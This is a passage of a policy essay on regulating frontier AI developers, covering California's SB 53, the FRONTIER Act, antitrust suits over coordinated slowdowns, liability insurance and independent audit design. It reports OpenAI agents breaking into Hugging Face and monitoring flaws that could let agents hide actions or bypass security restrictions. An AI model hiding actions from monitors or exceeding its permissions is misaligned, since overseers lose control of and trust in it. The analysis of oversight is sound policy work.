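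Elsewhere in the United States, Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue, but it died in the state senate. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 included protection for AI employees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the published summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such protection.

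### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that at that risk level the framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken the law by not following its published policy.

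OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had intended these safeguards only for a model that was both highly capable at cyberattacks and able to work alone for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex met the second condition.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Only that office can seek a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publish its argument but could not make OpenAI answer it in court. The lack of visible enforcement is hard to interpret because the state may have investigated and found nothing, may still be investigating, or may have decided the case was not worth bringing.

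Still, the law improved the quality of the dispute. The Midas Project could quote a text and connect it to a legal duty, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of a specific sentence. A company could much more easily deflect a complaint that it had been "irresponsible". The case also shows the weakness of letting a company write the standard, because a company that writes an unclear sentence is well placed to say what it meant.

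New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how either affects developers' conduct.

### What the fines could deter

The American fines are tiny compared with the money at stake. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while Europe's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%.

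Suppose, with invented figures, that such a company would gain $50 million by skipping a required test. It has an even chance of being caught, and exposure would cost it $60 million in lost business. The expected loss is $30 million, so it skips the test. Adding California's $1 million fine raises the expected loss to only $30.5 million, so the company still skips it. Adding the European fine instead raises the expected loss to $330 million, which is enough to make the company run the test. But if mandatory reports and protected employees raise the chance of detection to 90%, the expected loss under the California law becomes $54.9 million, all but $0.9 million of it from reputational damage, and the company runs the test.

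SB 53 therefore works mostly by strengthening reputational incentives. It will have the least effect where those incentives are already weak, for instance when every leading developer has neglected the same precaution.

Lawsuits after a disaster could cost a company far more than any of these fines, but Saunders doubted that they would restrain a developer that had misjudged the risk. For example, if a release has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, the expected liability is $1 billion. A developer that puts the chance at 0.01% expects to pay only $10 million, so it would go ahead for a gain of $50 million. Courts also cannot collect more than a company and its insurers are able to pay. A duty to report, by contrast, works even if the developer believes there is no danger.

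Unlike rules, liability does not require legislators to know in advance which precaution would work. SB 1047 would have used this advantage by requiring developers to take "reasonable care". Compulsory insurance might also correct some misjudgements, because insurers must assess the risk themselves before setting a price, though they would have very little past experience to go on.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

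Two older industries offer some evidence on whether self-regulation works better when backed by sanctions. Askell and colleagues compared them briefly, but the details matter more for frontier AI than how the two industries rank.

The American chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but in the early years they faced no outside certification and no explicit penalty for breaking their promises. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used government data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members, and they found no evidence that joining made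 members improve faster.

King and Lenox thought companies could use membership as cover. A heavily polluting company gains more than a clean one from belonging to a respectable programme, and if nobody checks, it can join without changing anything. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members' slower improvement may partly reflect what kinds of company joined. The study is evidence that a promise without sanctions achieved little, but weaker evidence that it made matters worse.

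American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives when they meet, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of people who understand what its grade means. The grades also affect insurance costs.

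*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The regulator's order gave the board a reason to act on a fault the institute had found long before.

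INPO would be hard to copy in frontier AI. Its members had a strong interest in one another's safety, because an accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, and they were mostly regional monopolies that did not compete for the same customers. An AI developer might also suffer if a rival caused a disaster, but it can profit when a rival is delayed. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, so it is an example of narrow accountability supported by a public regulator, and its record is no evidence that the general public could have done the job.

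### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- **Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations** must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
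- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit of whether it does.
- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

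The spending test closes a gap in the state laws. A laboratory that spends $2 billion on development and earns $300 million a year would not be subject to California's main duties, but it would be a large developer under this bill. The fine is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $90 million for a single violation lasting three months.

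The most important power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Saunders had found no law in 2024 that would stop a company from releasing a model it knew to be critically dangerous, but this one would.

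The bill's general standard is much more permissive. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk by any margin. If the benefits barely exceeded the risks on the developer's own optimistic estimates, the developer would fail both Saunders's original tenfold margin and his later 95% test, but could claim to meet the bill's standard unless the verification organisation disagreed with the estimates.

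### Which government makes the rules

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, a restriction known as pre-emption. According to the summary, it was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that adds safety audits. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the purpose was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

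The industry makes the same case. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most. That is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general, since states enacted 131 of them in 2025 by the association's count. It applies poorly to frontier laws, whose main duties fall on a handful of companies with revenues in the hundreds of millions. California's and New York's frontier laws also use nearly the same definitions.

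Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them have had little success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already displaced some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission lacked the authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute.

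Pressure from Washington can still stop a state law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce it.

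After the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary she released on 19 November, her version would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one, making the Act a minimum standard. Someone would have to decide which of two differently worded laws protects people more. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

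Any bill must also get past the president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to produce lighter regulation than Democrats would like, and welcomes that result. This is plausible, because Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes if every member voted. Even a united party would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In its March 2026 proposals, the White House opposed any new federal body to regulate AI broadly, while the FRONTIER Act gives rule-making power to a new official in the Commerce Department.

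### Is it illegal to slow down together?

A law's greatest advantage over a promise may be that it binds every competitor at once. Developers that try to bind one another by agreement risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, earlier called xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

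Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", in the words of their complaint, but not to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but thinks private agreements between for-profit companies are the wrong way to prevent it.

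The plaintiffs would allow a company to stop alone, but Anthropic says that makes no sense while competitors carry on, and the lawsuit attacks the conditional cooperation that Anthropic would accept. To succeed, the plaintiffs will have to show that a few public statements amounted to an agreement. They rely mainly on replies that other companies' leaders made the day the essay appeared, and on a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories. Amodei proposed that competitors coordinate, and Altman agreed that they should pace the frontier, but neither set a speed that the others committed to.

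Amodei had foreseen the antitrust risk and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation. By late October, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) referred to more than one antitrust suit. The law firm warned that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, might add to the risk.

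A waiver would let companies talk, but it would let them agree on whatever suited them. If Congress instead required every frontier developer to finish the same tests before a release, none would need a competitor's consent. Outsiders could also object to the rule before it took effect.

### Capture, old rules and paperwork

Critics of regulation often warn that companies will end up controlling their regulator. Frontier developers have more money and expertise than almost any agency, and Anthropic's success against the Frontier Model Division shows that they can shape a law before it passes. The FRONTIER Act would place its new official in the Commerce Department, which is supposed to promote American business. The department's recent handling of chip exports adds to the concern. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, its agents had spent months investigating a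 large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

Having several enforcers reduces the danger that a developer could avoid a lawsuit by winning over one office. Under the bill, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in could sue for most violations. Emergency orders lack this protection because only the Secretary of Commerce can issue them. According to the summary, these orders are the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary is unwilling to act, the bill's strongest power goes unused.

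Rules also go out of date. Fiefia made this argument against a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, telling the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The same argument applies to a federal standard if Congress cannot revise it quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let the new official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary includes no power to lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, a threshold of 10²⁶ will not cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction.

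A legal duty to follow one's own framework also rewards vague frameworks. A prosecutor can more easily show that a company broke its framework if it names the test, the pass mark and the date than if it promises only "appropriate testing". After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a cautious lawyer would probably advise every developer to promise less. The Act would address this by having the Commerce official set minimum contents for frameworks within 180 days. This would prevent the emptiest documents, but it would not show whether a test was any good, since a developer can run every test on a list and learn little from them.

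### Rivals abroad

The objection that regulation would let a less careful foreign rival win the race depends on what the law requires. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents takes a large developer some staff time and causes it some embarrassment, which seems unlikely to decide a race between companies that spend billions of dollars a year. Some foreign companies also have to follow these laws. A Chinese developer that offers a model in the European Union must meet the European rules, though one that serves only China does not.

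A 90-day stop order could cause an American developer to lose its lead to a competitor that no American official can suspend. Under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, restraining only the leader can still make a disaster less likely, but only if the rival fears one too. If a real rival is indifferent to the danger, the suspension may only change who causes the disaster. If the suspended AI model would have caused a disaster by itself, the lead was not worth keeping. The Secretary of Commerce would have to judge which case applied, possibly within days and largely on evidence the developer supplied.

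## What independent audit adds

An independent audit could give officials and the public an outsider's account of a developer. The auditor examines evidence that the company doesn't publish, checks the company's claims and controls against it, and makes the conclusion public. The public then only has to judge whether to believe the auditor, which is hard but doesn't require knowing how to test a model.

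Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies could not replace independent audits by publishing more, because some of the evidence should stay secret and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. The profession they propose barely exists. They estimate that organisations specialising in outside assessment of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff for it. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could gain business if the profession grew, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company.

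How much a clean audit report should reassure people depends on how often the auditor finds faults that exist. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in five has a serious hidden fault. If an auditor finds 80% of such faults and never reports one that doesn't exist, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5%. If the auditor finds only 20% of them, a clean report with exactly the same wording lowers it to about 17%.

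The public therefore needs some reason outside the report to think that the auditor investigated thoroughly. That reason must come from the way the audit works: who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, what standard the auditor applies, who reads the report, and who can act on it.

### Four layers and two deadlines

The audit commitment that covers most of the leading American developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

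1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

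On 3 December the companies met administration officials and set the first deadlines. According to CNA (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will implement the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline will not have broken the law.

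The Accord leaves most of the audit's design open. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the text does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation. But she is right about the text, which says little more about the auditor than that it should be independent and external.

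### Choosing the auditor

Each company that signed the Accord will hire its own auditor. OpenAI likewise chose to invite METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Letting developers choose who examines them can cause problems even when everyone acts in good faith. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts and need the developer's cooperation to see its next model. Even an evaluator who takes no fee could lose that access by publishing an unwelcome finding. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to choose the auditor who demands least.

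A more ambitious idea is for the state to decide who may be an auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball's case for this before arguing against it. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license competing independent verification organisations to certify developers against them. Hadfield calls this arrangement, which Bova and colleagues modelled, a regulatory market. Ball likens it to bank supervision. In his version, developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

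The case for private verifiers is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and their rules go out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep their methods current. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. In both cases, though, a government agency decides. The piece's third comparison, the financial audit, is closer to what the bill proposes because the audited company hires the auditor.

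The AI Frontiers essay criticises most current proposals for letting developers select and pay the organisations that certify them. Licensing keeps out unqualified verifiers, but developers still choose among the licensed ones. Competition then rewards the verifiers that developers prefer, which may be those with the best methods or those that ask the fewest difficult questions.

Credit ratings offer some evidence on which is likelier, since companies that issue bonds generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used Fitch's growth to study how competition affected the other two agencies' ratings. Where Fitch had gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings.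 Their ratings also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

That is evidence against the idea that competition among verifiers will raise standards, but it isn't conclusive. Fitch's share didn't vary at random across industries, and it may have grown most where ratings were changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang tried to allow for this in a 2015 re-examination and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

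An AI verifier's mistakes would also be harder to detect than a credit rating agency's. Bonds default often enough that investors eventually learn which agency was too generous. But a verifier that wrongly certifies a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe will look right 99 times in 100, so the government that licensed it would have to find its mistakes some other way.

According to the AI Frontiers essay, a Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it entirely. California's SB 813, in the version the essay describes, offered developers protection from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the attorney general.

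The essay reports that SB 813 failed, but later reports say that it became law in September 2026. Crowell & Moring also mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. A second California bill, AB 1405, fits that description. Its 2025 text would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct. Such a register makes a bad auditor easier to identify, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient auditor listed.

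### Paying the auditor

Making the fee independent of the result is an obvious first step, but Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. In other industries, people often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees, and had no other income, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with many other customers.

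Independent experts are also scarce, because many people who know frontier AI well own shares in the companies they would have to examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding any direct stake in the audited company, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. They would also impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors, though recent employees could do some narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

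The money could also come from a central fund run by a regulator, as in the Gujarat trial, from an industry-wide levy, or from the business customers who rely on the audits. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular scheme, because the evidence is limited, but they wanted to see progress towards one by the end of 2026. The Accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by the same date.

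Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The paper's very rough estimates range from $300,000 for the lightest audit to several million dollars a year for the most thorough. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of revenue.

### Insurers as referees

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing the developer's verifier with an insurer by legally requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, whereas a lenient verifier loses nothing until someone catches it. The insurer would still need to find out how dangerous a model was, so it might well hire the same auditors. But the insurer, not the developer, would choose and pay them, and it would want to know about any problems before setting the premium.

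The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, explains why liability appeals to lawyers in this field. Liability grows automatically with the risk, and developers often know which precautions are cheapest. If a developer must carry $10 billion of cover for a model with a 1% chance of causing that much damage, the insurer has to charge at least $100 million to break even. A safeguard that halved the risk could cut the premium by $50 million, so the developer would gain by installing it if it cost less than that.

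But the insurer has to be able to check that the safeguard exists. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers currently cannot tell which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurers had about 20 years to solve a similar problem, but their market matured without a way to verify what customers said about their security, so they could price the risk but did little to reduce it. An essay on the Institute for Law and AI's site leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from claims. That doubt carries some weight because it comes from an employee of the AI Underwriting Company, which sells this insurance.

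Insurance is even less effective at encouraging precautions against catastrophes. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, a precaution that cut its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But an insurer whose payout is capped at $10 billion would save only $10 million in expected claims, and would discount the premium by no more than that. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for everyday risks from using AI systems, and much less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

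Trout (2024) designed a compulsory disaster insurance programme for such risks. Developers above a threshold of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to its risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", roughly the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee could then be set without inspecting anyone's safeguards, but it would give developers little reward for having them, because two developers with training runs of the same size would pay the same however careful each had been.

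### What the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor can rule out. Their four AI Assurance Levels look like this:

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
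| 2, moderate | Months | Also some of the model's inner workings, logs, safety cases and staff from several departments | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud and anything outside the samples |
| 3, high | Years | All models, training data, safety-related messages and decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware and unannounced visits to sites | Entirely new methods of evasion |

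Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected the second to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The fourth is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee's target date, enough only for a quick first-level audit.

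An auditor can also be right about everything examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Developers run many models at once, including internal versions with more freedom than the public product, so a flagship chatbot may pass an audit while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. A flawless audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including who makes decisions and where the computing power goes.

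The investigation of that breach gives an idea of the access outsiders get. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Two of them came from METR and one from Redwood. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. Wijk and colleagues instead list the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth.

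The investigators used AI models to help analyse what the agents had done. Wijk said these models often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. This limits how far automation could make audits cheaper, since the models doing the checking were similar to the ones under investigation. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough inquiry would require outsiders to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

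### Three weeks inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. This arrangement could avoid much of this hurry. The best public evidence of how it might work comes from a pilot that ended a month before Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit such evaluators.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. This arrangement resembles the "clean rooms" that companies use to share secrets before a merger, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a model. It also addresses developers' stated fear that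 embedded evaluators will carry secrets to a rival.

The two researchers found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Another might have let its Codex programming agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. This is probably the strongest evidence so far that outsiders with access can find weaknesses that a developer misses, because OpenAI had its own security staff and strong reasons to examine its monitoring closely that month.

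A three-week visit doesn't provide continuing access, though, and a pilot that came before a promise isn't evidence that the company kept it. As of early December 2026, the public evidence did not establish that either OpenAI or Anthropic had a permanent arrangement. An outsider could settle the question fairly easily if the companies published the evaluators' names, their start dates and what their contracts let them see.

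### Working as intended

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a control that responds only to extreme problems can still pass. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, and leaves the companies to work out standards themselves.

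Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, which at least prevents a company from skipping a year. But a developer can still pass easily if the auditor checks it only against its own vague framework. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the precautions themselves are adequate. That is much harder because, according to Brundage and colleagues, there are no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for the purpose.

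Detailed audit criteria let a developer know exactly what to prepare for, but if the criteria are loose, two auditors can reach opposite conclusions and the developer can hire the friendlier one. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals and let auditors choose their methods, but require them to record the tests and pass marks before seeing any results. Developers would also have to promise not to train their models on an auditor's questions.

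### Readers, and people who can act

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the embedded pilot. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. Some division of this kind is reasonable when a report describes ways to defeat a company's monitoring. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators, and everyone else would get a standard summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

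It matters whether an auditor can discuss redactions. In August, Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from what they noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers could use that statement to judge how far to trust the rest of the report, and it revealed no secrets. In the October summary, METR and Redwood were not free to disclose redactions independently, though they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

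At the end of the pilot, OpenAI also fixed its own faults, and METR and Redwood reported that they had not verified the fixes. That may be good enough when a developer wants to fix a problem. A finding that would delay a release while a rival is close is a harder case. Under the Accord, such a finding would go to the board committee, and the experience of OpenAI's board in 2023 is a reason not to expect too much from directors who have to act alone.

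Under other arrangements, a government could withdraw a developer's licence, an insurer could refuse cover, or a court could treat a missing audit certificate as evidence of carelessness. With a liability shield, by contrast, the auditor's approval reduces what injured people can claim. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

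They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An equivalent for AI could repeat a sample of audits with the same access and revoke the accreditation of audit firms that did poor work. It would also give the public an estimate of how much each auditor misses, which they lacked in the example of the two identical reports. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would have to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

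### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose all of this works, and a well-paid, independent auditor with complete access concludes that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. Even if the developer and its critics accept that figure, they can still disagree about whether to release the model, and the auditor's skill gives it no special authority to decide for them. Saunders would probably have refused such odds for the Trinity test, but someone who expects the model to cure diseases might accept them.

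The schemes differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. The Accord leaves the decision with the companies. Under compulsory insurance, a developer may go ahead if it can afford the premium. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the FRONTIER Act, says the government would set the acceptable level of risk, through the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. That would take the decision away from people who profit from the release. American voters could in principle punish a government that chose badly, but people in other countries would bear the same risk without a vote.
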